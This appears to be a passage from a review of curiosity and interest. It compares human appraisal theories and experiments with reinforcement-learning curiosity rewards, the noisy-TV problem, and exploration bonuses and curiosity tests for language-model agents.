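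The reading study's result for novelty is particularly hard to interpret. Interest fell by 0.74 points for each extra point of novelty in the two-appraisal model, and by 0.53 in the larger one. Perhaps readers preferred relationship advice that matched their own experience. Another possible explanation is the scoring. In the diary study, the researchers asked how familiar and expected each event was, then reversed the scores. If the reading question also asked about familiarity and nobody reversed the answers, the negative numbers would mean that newer passages were more interesting. The main text of the article does not explain how the researchers scored the question, so the result should not count for or against novelty. In the other four settings, novelty had no detectable effect in the five-appraisal model.

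Dukes and colleagues suggest that the word "interest" may cover several states. They grouped the 685 diary events by how participants appraised them and tentatively identified three types. Achievement interest, as in doing a sudoku, involves little novelty but a lot of pleasantness, goal relevance and coping potential. Morbid interest, as in slowing down to look at a car crash, involves novelty and the violation of norms. Epistemic interest, as in watching a documentary, is pleasant, relevant, fairly new and fairly manageable. Different statistical criteria supported two, three or four groups, and the online study's results supported two. Still, the sudoku is a counterexample to the idea that interest always requires much novelty, and the car crash suggests that interest doesn't always require a goal.

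### When the answer might be unwelcome

Erdemli and colleagues give relevance a larger role in curiosity. They reason that because people ignore most of what they don't know, noticing a gap in one's knowledge can't be enough to cause curiosity. In their model, people quickly appraise each gap they notice. They become curious if the gap seems relevant and they feel able to handle what they might find. If it seems relevant but they doubt they could handle the answer, they become anxious and avoid it.

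Their example is someone who suspects their spouse of having an affair. That person may want to know the truth if they could end or repair the marriage, but may prefer not to find out if they cannot afford a divorce. They would understand the answer in either case, so the difference is in coping potential in the broad sense.

However, the first person may want the answer because it would help them decide what to do. Erdemli and colleagues recognise that wanting knowledge for such a purpose arguably isn't curiosity. Avoiding this difficulty would require a weaker meaning of "relevant", such as touching on a subject the person cares about.

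The paper is a review with no new data, and the evidence for its parts varies. Earlier studies found that novelty, uncertainty, personal value and coping potential each predict curiosity. Erdemli and colleagues also cite an experiment by Dubey, Griffiths and Lombrozo (2022) in which people became more curious about information when it was made to seem more useful. Because usefulness was manipulated, this is better evidence than Connelly's correlation. Other experiments found that people became more curious about an answer after guessing it. Erdemli and colleagues suggest that the guess makes the answer personally relevant, but it might just draw attention to what people don't know.

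The switch from curiosity to anxiety is mostly a proposal, but if it is right, it could limit exploration. People do seek out morbid facts and information they may regret learning, but researchers still need to test whether they do so only when they feel able to handle it. A direct test would change how manageable an answer seems while keeping it equally relevant. Brain imaging cannot replace this experiment. *Appraisals and neural representation of epistemic emotions* (Erdemli, 2025) compared scans of 97 people watching short videos with other people's ratings of the same videos, and found that activity related to appraisals was spread widely across the brain. That may help locate appraisals, but it does not show that changing one would make somebody curious.

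Erdemli and colleagues say that their model would be false if people were curious about knowledge gaps they judged both irrelevant and unmanageable. This test is too lenient. A more obvious counterexample would be idle curiosity about something irrelevant but easy to handle, such as the name of a stranger's dog.

### Curiosity as a guide to useful knowledge

Dubey and Griffiths ask what an ideal learner should be curious about, an approach called rational analysis. They imagine a learner that will encounter some things again and earn a reward whenever it responds to one correctly. It cannot learn about everything, so it must choose what to explore now.

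For each thing, let *p* be the probability that it will come up again, *h* the number of times the learner has already encountered it, and *γ* the speed at which the learner can learn about it. The learner's confidence that it would respond correctly is

*c* = 1 − e^(−*γh*)

Confidence starts at zero, rises quickly over the first few encounters, and then levels off. The value of the learner's knowledge is the sum of *p* × *c* over everything in its environment. Dubey and Griffiths identify curiosity about a thing with the rate at which further exposure to it would increase that value:

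curiosity ≈ *γ* × *p* × (1 − *c*)

An ideal learner is therefore most curious about things that it can learn quickly, will probably need, and does not yet know. These three factors correspond roughly to the ability to understand, goal relevance and novelty. Because the formula multiplies them, curiosity disappears if any of them is zero. The formula also suggests why people appraise whether they can understand something, since time spent on something they cannot learn is wasted, however new or important it is.

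The formula can also explain why some studies find that people are most curious about what they know least, while others find a peak at moderate uncertainty. If the past doesn't predict what will come up next, *p* is the same for everything. If learning speeds are also equal, curiosity is highest for completely unfamiliar things and falls as confidence grows.

In many environments, though, the things a learner has met most often are also the most likely to come up again. In the extreme case, *p* is proportional to *h*, and curiosity is proportional to *γh* × e^(−*γh*). Curiosity is then highest when *γh* equals 1, at a confidence of about 63%. The learner gains most from things it has met sometimes, because it already knows the things it meets constantly, and things it has never met will probably never matter.

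Dubey and Griffiths give the example of someone in San Francisco, who would normally be more curious about the local weather than about the weather in Kakamega, a town in Kenya. If they were about to move to Kakamega for a job, they would probably be more curious about the weather there. Dubey and Griffiths also ran an experiment that varied whether the things people were already confident about were the most likely to come up again. They report that, as predicted, curiosity peaked at moderate confidence in one environment and was highest at low confidence in the other.

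The weather example looks more like ordinary planning than curiosity, since someone moving to Kakamega needs to know what to pack. Dubey and Griffiths deliberately set that distinction aside. Their theory concerns what curiosity accomplishes, and they take no position on whether a curious person has a further goal in mind. The theory is therefore compatible with both sides of the dispute over relevance. People may tend to be curious because knowledge is usually useful, and still become absorbed in a polygon that has no use.

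The theory leaves out coping potential in the broad sense. It assumes that a wrong response brings the learner no reward but does no harm, and that exploring is always safe. The learner would be as curious about a venomous snake as about a harmless one if both were equally unfamiliar, easy to learn about and likely to turn up again.

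## Curiosity rewards and the human appraisals they match

Dubey and Griffiths' ideal learner is most curious about things that are unfamiliar, easy to learn and likely to be useful. Engineers have mostly built simpler rewards, which respond to only one or two of these properties. A small example brings out the differences. Suppose an agent can watch any of three things:

- A digital clock shows the hours and minutes. The agent already knows how clocks work, so it predicts every reading correctly.
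- A lamp flashes red or green in a code that repeats every eight flashes. The agent knows the length of the code but not the code itself, so it starts with 256 equally likely possibilities.
- A machine tosses a fair coin over and over. The agent does not know that the coin is fair, and at first it treats every bias, from always heads to always tails, as equally likely.

A person would probably find the lamp the most interesting, at least until they had worked out the code.

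### Rewards for novelty and surprise

The simplest curiosity reward depends on how often the agent has been in its present situation, or state:

reward = 1/√*n*

Here *n* is the number of visits to that state, including the current one. The agent earns 1 for its first visit, 0.5 for its fourth and 0.1 for its hundredth.

The coin has only two states, so it soon becomes familiar. After nine heads and nine tails, the agent earns 1/√10, or about 0.32, for the next toss. It earns roughly the same for the lamp's nineteenth flash, because counting colours cannot reveal a code. But the clock shows a new reading every minute for twelve hours, and the agent earns 1 for each of them. A count-based reward would therefore keep the agent watching the clock, even though it can learn nothing from it. The designer could prevent this by treating all the readings as one state. *Interestingness as an Inductive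 Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) points out that when there are more possible things than an agent can ever encounter, a count depends entirely on how the designer groups similar ones.

Counting also fails in most video games, where almost every screen differs slightly from all the earlier ones. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, got around this with two neural networks. One of them, the target, has random weights that never change, and it turns each screen *x* into a list of numbers, *f*(*x*). The other, the predictor, learns to produce the same numbers for the screens that the agent has seen. The reward is the predictor's error:

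reward = ‖*f̂*(*x*) − *f*(*x*)‖²

where *f̂*(*x*) is the predictor's list and the double bars measure the distance between the two lists. The numbers have no meaning of their own. They are useful because a network imitates well only on inputs that resemble the ones it learned from, so a large error suggests that the screen is unfamiliar. The coin would soon lose its attraction, since a picture of heads always produces the same target numbers. The clock probably would too, because one reading looks much like another.

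Prediction error measures surprise instead of novelty. In the system that Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, built, the agent predicts what it will see after each action, and the reward grows with its mistake:

reward = (*η*/2) ‖*φ̂*(*s*′) − *φ*(*s*′)‖²

Here *s*′ is what the agent sees next, *φ*(*s*′) is a network's summary of it, *φ̂*(*s*′) is the summary the agent predicted, and *η* sets the size of the reward. Pathak and colleagues used a summary because an agent that tried to predict every pixel would remain curious about leaves moving in a breeze. They trained the network to identify each action the agent took by comparing the views before and after it. The leaves don't help identify the action, so the training didn't push the network to include them in its summary.

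In some versions of this reward, the agent earns its surprise at an outcome, which is −log₂ *p* bits if it gave that outcome the probability *p*. It earns 0 bits from the clock. It earns 1 bit from each of the lamp's first eight flashes and nothing afterwards. It earns 1 bit from every coin toss for ever, which is why random input can trap an agent with this kind of reward. Pathak and colleagues' filter would probably remove the coin if a machine tosses it. But it might not if the agent tosses it by pressing a button, because a coin that has turned over is evidence that the agent pressed the button.

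Both systems are several generations old. An agent using random network distillation often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, a game whose rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. Such scores matter less today than the formulas, which researchers still reuse.

### Rewards for learning

Information gain is how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs:

reward = *D*ₖₗ(beliefs after ‖ beliefs before)

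*D*ₖₗ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures in bits how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Each of the lamp's first eight flashes halves the number of codes still possible, so the reward for each is 1 bit.

The coin's first toss earns about 0.28 bits on average. A head makes the tail-heavy biases less likely, but it rules out only a coin that always lands tails. After nine heads and nine tails, the agent is fairly confident that the coin is close to fair, and the next toss earns only about 0.035 bits. Yet the toss is as surprising as ever. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, prove a result that explains the difference:

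expected surprise = expected information gain + noise

The noise is the randomness that would remain if the agent knew the coin's exact bias, averaged over the biases it still thinks possible. For the first toss, 1 bit of surprise consists of 0.28 bits of information and 0.72 bits of noise. For the nineteenth, it consists of 0.035 bits of information and 0.965 bits of noise.

Learning progress, the reward associated with Oudeyer and Kaplan, pays the agent for improving its predictions:

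reward = old error − new error

If the first toss lands heads, the agent raises its probability of heads from 1/2 to 2/3. If it then predicted the same toss again, its surprise would be 0.58 bits instead of 1, so its learning progress is 0.42 bits. By the nineteenth toss, learning progress has fallen to 0.067 bits. Both figures are higher than the information gain because learning progress is measured on a toss the agent has already learned from.

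Compression progress, which Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, proposed as an explanation of curiosity, art, science and jokes, pays the agent for finding a shorter description of everything it has observed:

reward = *L*(before) − *L*(after)

*L* is the number of bits needed to describe the agent's model plus the number needed to describe its observations using that model. Suppose the agent had not known that the lamp's code repeats, and had stored the first 800 flashes individually, using 800 bits. If it then noticed the repetition, which it could do just by going over old observations, it could instead store the eight-flash code and an instruction to repeat it a hundred times. That might take 30 bits and earn a reward of 770. The agent could not shorten a record of 800 fair coin tosses this way.

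The table gives the average reward for the first observation and for the nineteenth, for the rewards that have simple numerical values here.

| Reward | Clock | Lamp | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count-based novelty | 1, then 1 | 1, then about 0.32 | 1, then 0.32 |
| Prediction error (bits) | 0, then 0 | 1, then 0 | 1, then 1 |
| Information gain (bits) | 0, then 0 | 1, then 0 | 0.28, then 0.035 |
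| Learning progress (bits) | 0, then 0 | 1, then 0 | 0.42, then 0.067 |

### Which appraisals the rewards match

Count-based rewards and random network distillation correspond to one part of novelty–complexity, the judgement that something is new or unfamiliar. Prediction error corresponds to another part, the judgement that it is unexpected. These rewards match complexity less well. A polygon with 160 sides is still complex on the twentieth viewing, when the count-based reward has fallen to 0.22. An agent can also predict a still picture of a polygon perfectly, however many sides the polygon has.

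None of these rewards depends on whether the agent can understand what it sees. A chess beginner predicts a grandmaster's moves less accurately than a good club player does, so if interest tracked prediction error, the beginner would find the game more interesting. In the studies of film and art, however, experts were more interested than novices.

Information gain, learning progress and compression progress are closer to Silvia's model. They give no reward for the familiar clock, little for the coin after a few tosses, and the most for the lamp while the agent is working out the code. But they measure understanding the agent has achieved, whereas coping potential is a person's judgement that they are able to understand. Someone might read the first chapter of a book on quantum mechanics with great interest and learn nothing. They would have high coping potential but no learning progress.

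A low learning reward also does not distinguish boredom from confusion, which Silvia's model attributes to different appraisals. An agent watching the coin eventually earns almost no learning reward. A person watching it would be bored rather than confused, because they understand coins well enough to know there is nothing more to find out.

None of these rewards includes goal relevance unless a designer adds it, partly because of how intrinsic motivation is defined. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, repeats a definition under which an activity is intrinsically motivating if its interest depends mainly on comparing information from different stimuli, "independently of their semantics", meaning regardless of what the information is about.

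Pathak and colleagues designed their filter to ignore whatever neither affects the agent nor responds to its actions, but this does not reliably pick out what is useful to the agent. For example, a switch that turns on a useless light would pass the filter, while a weather forecast that bears on the agent's task next week might not.

Dubey and Griffiths' formula makes curiosity depend on usefulness through multiplication. Adding a task reward to a curiosity reward does not create this dependence, because the agent still earns reward for exploring things unrelated to its task.

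### How well the rewards predict people's ratings

Few researchers have compared these formulas directly with human interest. *Measuring and Modeling Physical Intrinsic Motivation* (Martinez, Binder and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest comparison here. The team asked 1,800 people to rate how interesting they found short simulated videos of objects colliding, rolling, falling and so on. The videos showed eight kinds of scene, with 150 videos of each. The team also trained a neural network to predict how the objects would move, and calculated how much reward each video would earn under several formulas.

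Prediction error matched people's ratings best, with an average correlation of 0.36. People agreed with one another closely enough that a perfect model could have reached about 0.94, so prediction error achieved a little under 40% of that maximum. Learning progress correlated positively with the ratings at some points in the network's training and negatively at others.

This seems to favour surprise over learning as an account of human interest, but it was not a fair test of learning progress. The learning progress measured was the network's, whereas adults who have seen many things fall over probably learn very little from another video of dominoes. The scenes were also easy to understand. If coping potential was high for every video, Silvia's model would predict that interest depends mostly on novelty–complexity, so prediction error would do well. A better test would include scenes that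 people could not make sense of and scenes that were just noise.

People also liked to see things crash into each other. When Martinez and colleagues combined prediction error with one other measure, the number of collisions helped most, though it indicates little about what anyone could learn. A model that used only simple features, such as the objects' positions and speeds, reached an average correlation of 0.51. But it had been fitted to the ratings, and it failed on scenes of dropped objects and draped cloth.

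In an earlier study of block towers, *Measuring and predicting variation in the interestingness of physical structures*, Holdaway, Bear and colleagues (2021) found that people rated taller towers as more interesting and also tended to prefer towers that looked about to fall over. Prediction error does not easily explain these ratings, because the towers were still pictures and there was nothing to mispredict. People may have been imagining what might happen next or admiring how hard the tower would be to build, and none of the standard rewards includes either.

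### Comparing the rewards in simulations

A reward can help an agent explore well even if it models human interest poorly. In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025) simulated agents with six rewards in mazes of 100 locations. They measured how quickly the agents found every location, how evenly the agents divided their visits among them, and how accurately the agents learned where each action led.

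Agents that sought information gain were generally best at finding locations and learning the layout, with agents that sought surprise close behind in many mazes. Agents that sought novelty were best at visiting all locations evenly. But the ranking depended heavily on the maze. In mazes where many actions led back to the same trap, novelty-seeking agents were best at finding new locations, because agents that sought surprise or information kept trying untested actions and falling in. In mazes with many branches, novelty-seeking agents could be among the worst, because they sometimes headed for rarely visited places without trying the other exits on the way. Agents that sought surprise tended to stay in places where some actions had random results, even after they had learned everything useful there.

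These results also make the human evidence harder to interpret. Gruaz and colleagues note that an earlier experiment found novelty to be the main drive of human exploration, but it used an environment much like the mazes where novelty works well. People might explore differently in other environments.

An equal mixture of novelty and information gain rewards performed close to the best on all three measures across 135 kinds of maze. The mixture only partly matches the human appraisals of novelty–complexity and ability to understand, because it adds the two rewards, so an agent would still be rewarded for novelty that taught it nothing.

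The simulations also included empowerment, a reward for being in places where the agent's actions have many different and predictable results. Of the six rewards, it is the closest to coping potential in the broad sense. It performed poorly in every kind of maze. An agent cannot predict the results of actions it has never tried, so unexplored places seemed to offer few options, and the agents tended to stay where they had already been. An agent rewarded only for being able to cope might therefore explore very little.

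### Predicting what will be learnable

An agent driven by the learning rewards has to spend time on something before it can find out how much it will learn. This is a practical problem, and it also limits how well these rewards match human interest, which people use to decide whether to start.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber define interestingness as a prediction of future compression progress. They represent anything an agent might study as a string of 0s and 1s, and ask how short a program could reproduce it. A longer search sometimes finds a much shorter program, which amounts to discovering a new pattern. They then ask whether past discoveries predict future ones.

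Under two common mathematical assumptions about which strings are likely, past discoveries predict further ones only if they are recent. The chance of another discovery roughly halves for each extra bit of complexity that the search covers without finding anything. Under a third assumption, which penalises slow programs, the chance is close to zero from the start.

The proofs involve running times that no real computer could reach, so Herrmann and Schmidhuber also ran experiments. They ran every program up to a certain length in three very simple programming systems, including about 2.3 billion programs in one of them. In all three systems, recent progress was a sign of further progress. These programs are far simpler than the subjects a capable agent would study, but the rule is easy to apply. An agent choosing between things to study prefers the one it has most recently learned something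 from.

This reward is closer to coping potential than the older rewards are, since someone who has just made progress with a subject often feels able to go further. But people also judge whether they can understand something before they have made any progress with it. Readers in Silvia's poem experiment felt able to understand the poem after being told only that it was about sharks.

### Exploration bonuses for language models

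Researchers now use curiosity rewards to train large language models. As *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains, a model learning to solve reasoning problems usually earns a reward only for a correct final answer, and one early mistake can ruin the whole solution. Models also tend to settle too soon on a few familiar ways of answering.

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, address this by paying a model for answers that it finds surprising:

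bonus = −(1/*T*) Σ log *π*(*oₜ*)

*T* is the number of words or word fragments in the answer, and *π*(*oₜ*) is the probability the model gave each one just before writing it. The bonus is large when the model writes something it had given a low probability. Since a model could earn a large bonus by writing nonsense, the researchers limit the bonus to a fraction of the reward for correctness. Their method raised scores by about three points on AIME, an American mathematics competition. They had also tried counting, but their system for grouping similar answers put most of them into the same few groups.

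*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists several of the many variations other teams have tried, including random network distillation and rewards for answers that differ in meaning. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) combines a bonus for answers that produce unusual activity inside the model with a "usefulness bonus" inspired by Schmidhuber's theory. The bonuses do not always help. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), a model given a small bonus for retrieving documents that no other attempt had retrieved gained less than a model rewarded only for correct answers. But a hardware problem stopped the first model's training after 700 of 1,000 steps, so the comparison is weak.

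*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should not call such methods curiosity. Dai and colleagues' bonus depends on how unusual the model's own words are, so a model could earn it without finding out anything about the world. The same is true of having a model produce many varied answers and choosing the best.

On their account, a curious agent has to predict how its environment will respond, improve those predictions as it acts, choose actions because it expects to learn from them, and keep what it has learned. A fully open-ended curious agent would also choose its own questions. They give the example of an agent investigating a new material, which is curious if it works out which experiment would best distinguish between its hypotheses and uses the result to choose the next experiment. An agent that thinks of many hypotheses and tests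 them in an arbitrary order is only sampling, on this view.

The distinction is useful and fits the history of the formulas well. Even simple prediction error concerns what the agent will observe, whereas Dai and colleagues' bonus concerns what the model will write. But the requirement to keep what one learns seems too strict. Amayuelas and colleagues would not count an agent as curious if it loses everything it has learned at the end of a conversation. Yet someone with severe amnesia may still want to know what is in a parcel, even though they will forget within minutes.

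The requirement matters because language models can learn temporarily from what they read. A model shown several examples of an unfamiliar code may predict the next one correctly although its weights have not changed. Researchers call this in-context learning. They could use it to measure learning progress with little compute, by comparing the model's later predictions with and without a particular observation.

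Elmoznino and colleagues show that this works only in some environments. If a model is watching a video of a ball on a staircase, hiding one frame makes the next harder to predict because the model no longer knows where the ball is, even if seeing the hidden frame would teach it nothing about how balls move. They prove that when each situation depends on the one before, no reward calculated from a finite number of such predictions can always equal information gain on average. The method does work when each experiment stands alone, and they used it to train agents that explored efficiently.

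### Whether language-model agents behave curiously

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested what language models do when they are free to explore by placing a complete, clearly labelled solution to each task in the agent's working environment. On a set of command-line tasks, agents came across the solution in about 80% of runs but looked at it or used it in only 37% to 50%. In 97.5% of attempts at a set of everyday digital tasks, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b read that a certain command would return the full solution, but it ran the command in only 0.5% of attempts. Allowing this model to reason for longer raised its use of the solutions on the command-line tasks from 11% to 37%.

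Engländer and colleagues call this a lack of "environmental curiosity", but the solutions were directly useful, so even an agent with no curiosity had a good reason to open them. The result suggests that the agents were bad at recognising valuable information. Some may instead have avoided the solutions because using them would have been cheating.

A potion-brewing game comes closer to testing curiosity itself. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models with 175 people who had played the game earlier. On each turn, the player chose one of six potions and guessed its recipe. Players earned no money or course credit for learning recipes and did not know there would be a test at the end.

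People usually worked through the potions. They correctly brewed their chosen potion on 40% of turns, then scored 64% on a test of every recipe. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than people during the game but much worse on the test than in the game, because they had found an easy recipe and kept repeating it. This is roughly what one would expect from a player motivated more by success than by knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead learned almost all the recipes and moved between potions much as people did.

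The differences between models are a reason not to generalise about how curious language models are. These experiments also mainly used models from 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. Molinaro and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and when they asked it to think step by step, its scores in the game and the test were closer together.

### Feeling, fatigue, fear and social norms

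Even a reward that matched all three appraisals would omit much of human interest. Interest includes a feeling, such as that of being absorbed in a book, whereas a curiosity reward is only a number. The formulas do not help answer the separate question of whether any program has feelings.

People also get tired, and may stop reading a fascinating book at midnight because they can't keep their eyes open. The learning rewards have a counterpart to boredom, but they do not fall just because the agent has been working for sixteen hours. An agent with new things to learn could keep exploring as long as its computer was running.

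The absence of fear is more important. Burda and colleagues plotted their agent's curiosity reward as it played Montezuma's Revenge, and many of the peaks came when it lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy. Dying produced a high reward because it was unusual. They also found that an agent working only for the curiosity reward explored more when its calculation of future rewards continued past "game over". For such an agent, the only drawback of dying is having to replay parts of the game that are no longer new. That is reasonable in a video game, but a person exploring a real cave could be hurt or killed.

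Breaking a social norm can make an event more interesting, as in Dukes and colleagues' example of a car crash, but norms also stop people from satisfying their curiosity. Someone who finds a colleague's diary may badly want to read it and still leave it closed. Under any of the formulas above, an unread diary is just a source of new information. A designer could add a penalty for opening it, but the curiosity reward would still favour reading it.

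## Distraction by noise and by trivial novelty

A curiosity reward can distract an agent with things it cannot learn, such as how a fair coin will land, or with things it can learn but has no reason to, such as every number plate in a car park. An agent rewarded for learning should stop trying to predict the coin, but it may go on memorising number plates for as long as new cars arrive.

Researchers distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world. More data can reduce only epistemic uncertainty.

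### The noisy-TV problem

Suppose an agent in a maze earns reward for prediction error. One room has a television that switches to a random channel whenever the agent presses a button. The television has 1,024 equally likely channels, each showing a single still picture.

At first everything in the maze is surprising, so the agent earns reward by walking around. As its predictions improve, it earns less from the corridors. The television stays as surprising as ever because the agent cannot predict which picture will come next, even after memorising all 1,024, so each button press still earns log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of reward. The learning algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour brings the most reward, and the agent ends up pressing the button instead of exploring the maze.

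*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) explains that noise distracts even an agent with a perfect model of its environment. The agent's average reward equals the entropy, or randomness, of what happens next, so it seeks out the most random events it can find. Events that aren't truly random can have the same effect if the agent has a weak learning algorithm, too small a model or only a partial view of the world. For example, the cards in a shuffled pack are in a fixed order, but turning them over still surprises an agent that can't see that order.

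Burda and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, most of them Atari games, without running into this problem, so they built a test for it. The agent started in a maze of nine rooms, in the room furthest from a goal. When the only reward was for reaching the goal, the agent never found it. When the researchers added a reward for prediction error, it usually learned to get there every time. They then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal reliably with enough training.

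The television also slowed a version of the agent that used Pathak and colleagues' filter, presumably because the agent's own actions changed the channel.

### How newer methods fare

Random network distillation rewards unfamiliar images instead of wrong predictions, so a television with a few channels should soon lose its attraction. A television that keeps showing new images is a harder test. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) describes a maze in which the agent carried the television around and could watch it at any time. Watching it earned a higher curiosity reward than anything else the researchers measured. They then gave the agent a memory of past surprises, which lowered the reward for familiar kinds of surprise. The memory reduced the television's attraction but did not remove it. The agent with the memory was still the only curious agent to outperform one with no curiosity reward, and the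 improvement was moderate.

An agent can spend more time watching a television without failing much more often. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compares an agent using random network distillation with one that learns to reach a specified goal. The first agent spent roughly two to four times as long in the room with the television, but adding the television reduced its success rate by only about 11%, compared with 8% for the other agent.

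Noise can easily mislead researchers too. In the same experiment, the distracted agent visited 91% of all possible states, compared with 36% for the goal-seeking agent, because the changing television multiplied the number of states. Anyone who judged exploration by counting states would have concluded that the distracted agent explored much better.

One remedy is to estimate how much of the prediction error is unavoidable and subtract it from the reward. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) tests this in a small world of connected rooms, where one of the agent's actions fills about half its view with random numbers. The noise greatly reduced how many places an ordinary prediction-error agent visited, but had almost no effect on the agent whose reward excluded the expected noise.

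Hou, An and Du (2025) object in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* that separating the two kinds of uncertainty often takes a great deal of data, so noise can dominate early training. They instead reward the agent for improving its predictions. One network predicts the next observation, and another estimates how large the error would have been before the latest round of learning. The reward is that estimate minus the actual error. Random static should earn the agent nothing on average, because learning does not make static easier to predict. In their tests, this agent explored more of a noisy maze than agents using rival methods and scored higher in Atari games.

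These results are encouraging, but the noise in such tests is artificial and easy to tell apart from everything else. Real noise often comes mixed with things worth learning. A share price, for example, moves partly because of news and partly for no reason anyone can identify. Hou and colleagues describe exploration in the presence of noise as an open problem.

### Whether people have the same weakness

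Most people would not watch television static for long. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) describes a common view in cognitive science that people care more about how quickly their uncertainty falls than about uncertainty itself. If so, they should give up on anything they cannot learn once they have had time to discover that they cannot learn it.

Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, tested this with an online guessing game played by 382 people. On each turn, a player saw a cartoon monster from one of four families, guessed which of two foods it liked, and found out whether the guess was right. In three families, the monster's appearance determined what it liked, by rules of increasing difficulty. In the fourth, the answer was random. Players first made 15 practice guesses on each family, then another 250 on whichever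 families they wanted.

The researchers didn't tell participants that one of the four families was random and so couldn't be learned. They asked 196 people to learn as much as possible about all four families and said there would be a test. These people spent 36.9% of their 250 guesses on the random family, more than on any other. The remaining 186 people had less reason to learn, since they could play however they liked, and they spent 23.4% of their guesses on it, close to the 25% expected from choosing at random.

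They were being reasonable, since a difficult rule looks random until you discover it. The group expecting a test also learned more overall, with 88 people mastering all three learnable families, compared with 52 in the other group.

Ten and colleagues then tried to predict each person's choices from two measures, their recent success with each family and how much that success had changed (their learning progress). For over 70% of people in each group, a model using both measures fitted better than one using either alone. Among people whose choices depended mainly on learning progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly chose the families they were getting wrong.

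This is good evidence that people keep track of their progress, but weaker evidence that they seek it. Each person's weight on learning progress could range from −1 to 1. The average was 0.08 among people playing freely and 0.06 among those expecting a test, with a standard deviation of about 0.64 in both groups. Many people must therefore have had negative weights, which means they tended to avoid the families where their success was changing.

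Poli and colleagues found a clearer preference for progress. In their game, 55 students picked one of three characters, watched it hide behind a hedge, and clicked where they thought it would reappear. One character kept reappearing around the same place, but with a lot of scatter. Another had little scatter, but the place it reappeared around changed often. The third was in between on both. Players earned nothing for good guesses and could switch characters whenever they liked.

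When learning progress was one standard deviation higher, players were about 12% less likely to switch characters. When they did switch, a one-standard-deviation advantage in expected progress multiplied the odds of choosing a character by 1.27. The same advantage in novelty multiplied them by 2.39, although the effect of novelty faded as the game went on. Players therefore seem to have used progress to decide when to leave a character, and mostly novelty to decide which one to choose next.

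One weakness is how Poli and colleagues measured progress. They fitted a model to the players' guesses and compared its error on each turn with its error on the turn before. If a character reappeared far from the expected place and then happened to reappear close to it, the drop in error counted as progress even though nobody had learned anything. Some players may simply have stayed with a character after a lucky guess. Also, none of the three characters was pure noise. Players liked the scattered one least and did not get better at predicting it, but they could still learn roughly where it hid.

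People will also try things that are far too hard for them. In Baranes, Oudeyer and Gottlieb (2014), *The effects of task difficulty, novelty and the size of the search*, 52 adults played at least 70 short games in which they pressed a key as moving dots crossed a line. They chose the speed, and their pay did not depend on how well they did. Most began with slow games and moved to faster ones, and a majority eventually tried the fastest, where they hit only about 10% of the dots.

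People can try an impossible game without getting stuck on it. The players may have wanted to see how fast the games went, which takes one or two attempts to find out. But a sense of progress doesn't seem to have guided their choices. After the session, Baranes and colleagues asked some of the players how much they had improved at particular games. The answers were unrelated to their actual improvement or to how often they had chosen each game. Players tended to think they had improved most at the games they were best at. However, actual improvement was small, so they had little progress to notice.

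Infants appear to have a simpler way of avoiding noise. In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) showed 42 infants aged seven to eight months a screen that repeatedly lifted to reveal either a toy or nothing. The infants were most likely to look away when an event was very predictable or very surprising. They were 5% more likely to look away for each standard deviation increase in a measure of how far the event was from average surprisingness, a result that was barely statistically significant. In a second experiment, in which 30 infants watched toys pop out of three boxes, the increase was 31%. *Attention Shifts to More Complex Structures With Experience* describes similar preferences for medium complexity in children and adults.

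This preference for moderate surprise would not protect a learner from a noisy television, though. In the first experiment, infants were least likely to look away from events that carried about 1.25 bits of surprise. If the toy appeared at random half the time, every event would carry about 1 bit once the infant had learned the odds, which is close to the level that best held their attention. To avoid noise, a learner has to notice that its predictions are not improving, and this preference does not require that.

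### A random region that people kept exploring

The strongest evidence that people can be distracted by a noisy television comes from an experiment by Modirshanechi and colleagues in which people moved between 61 pictures to find a reward. Fifty of the pictures formed a random region with no reward, which participants could enter from the fourth location on the route to the reward. At every picture in the region, one button led back to the route, and the other two led to another of the 50 at random.

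Each participant had to reach a goal five times. The researchers made it almost impossible to reach more than one of the three goals, so that each participant would keep finding the same one. That goal was worth 2, 3 or 4 francs, depending on the participant's group. After finding it once, participants could have gone straight back along the same route, but many returned to the random region instead.

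Among the 57 people in the analysis, those whose goal was worth more spent less time in the region, with a correlation of about −0.5, and also less time searching overall. But even some of the 4-franc group went back. The 21 people in the 2-franc group showed no sign of searching less from one round to the next, although a modest decline could easily go undetected in a group that small.

Getting lost does not explain this behaviour. When asked at the end to draw the connections between some of the pictures, 30 of the 57 participants correctly drew the whole path from the traps to the last location before the goal.

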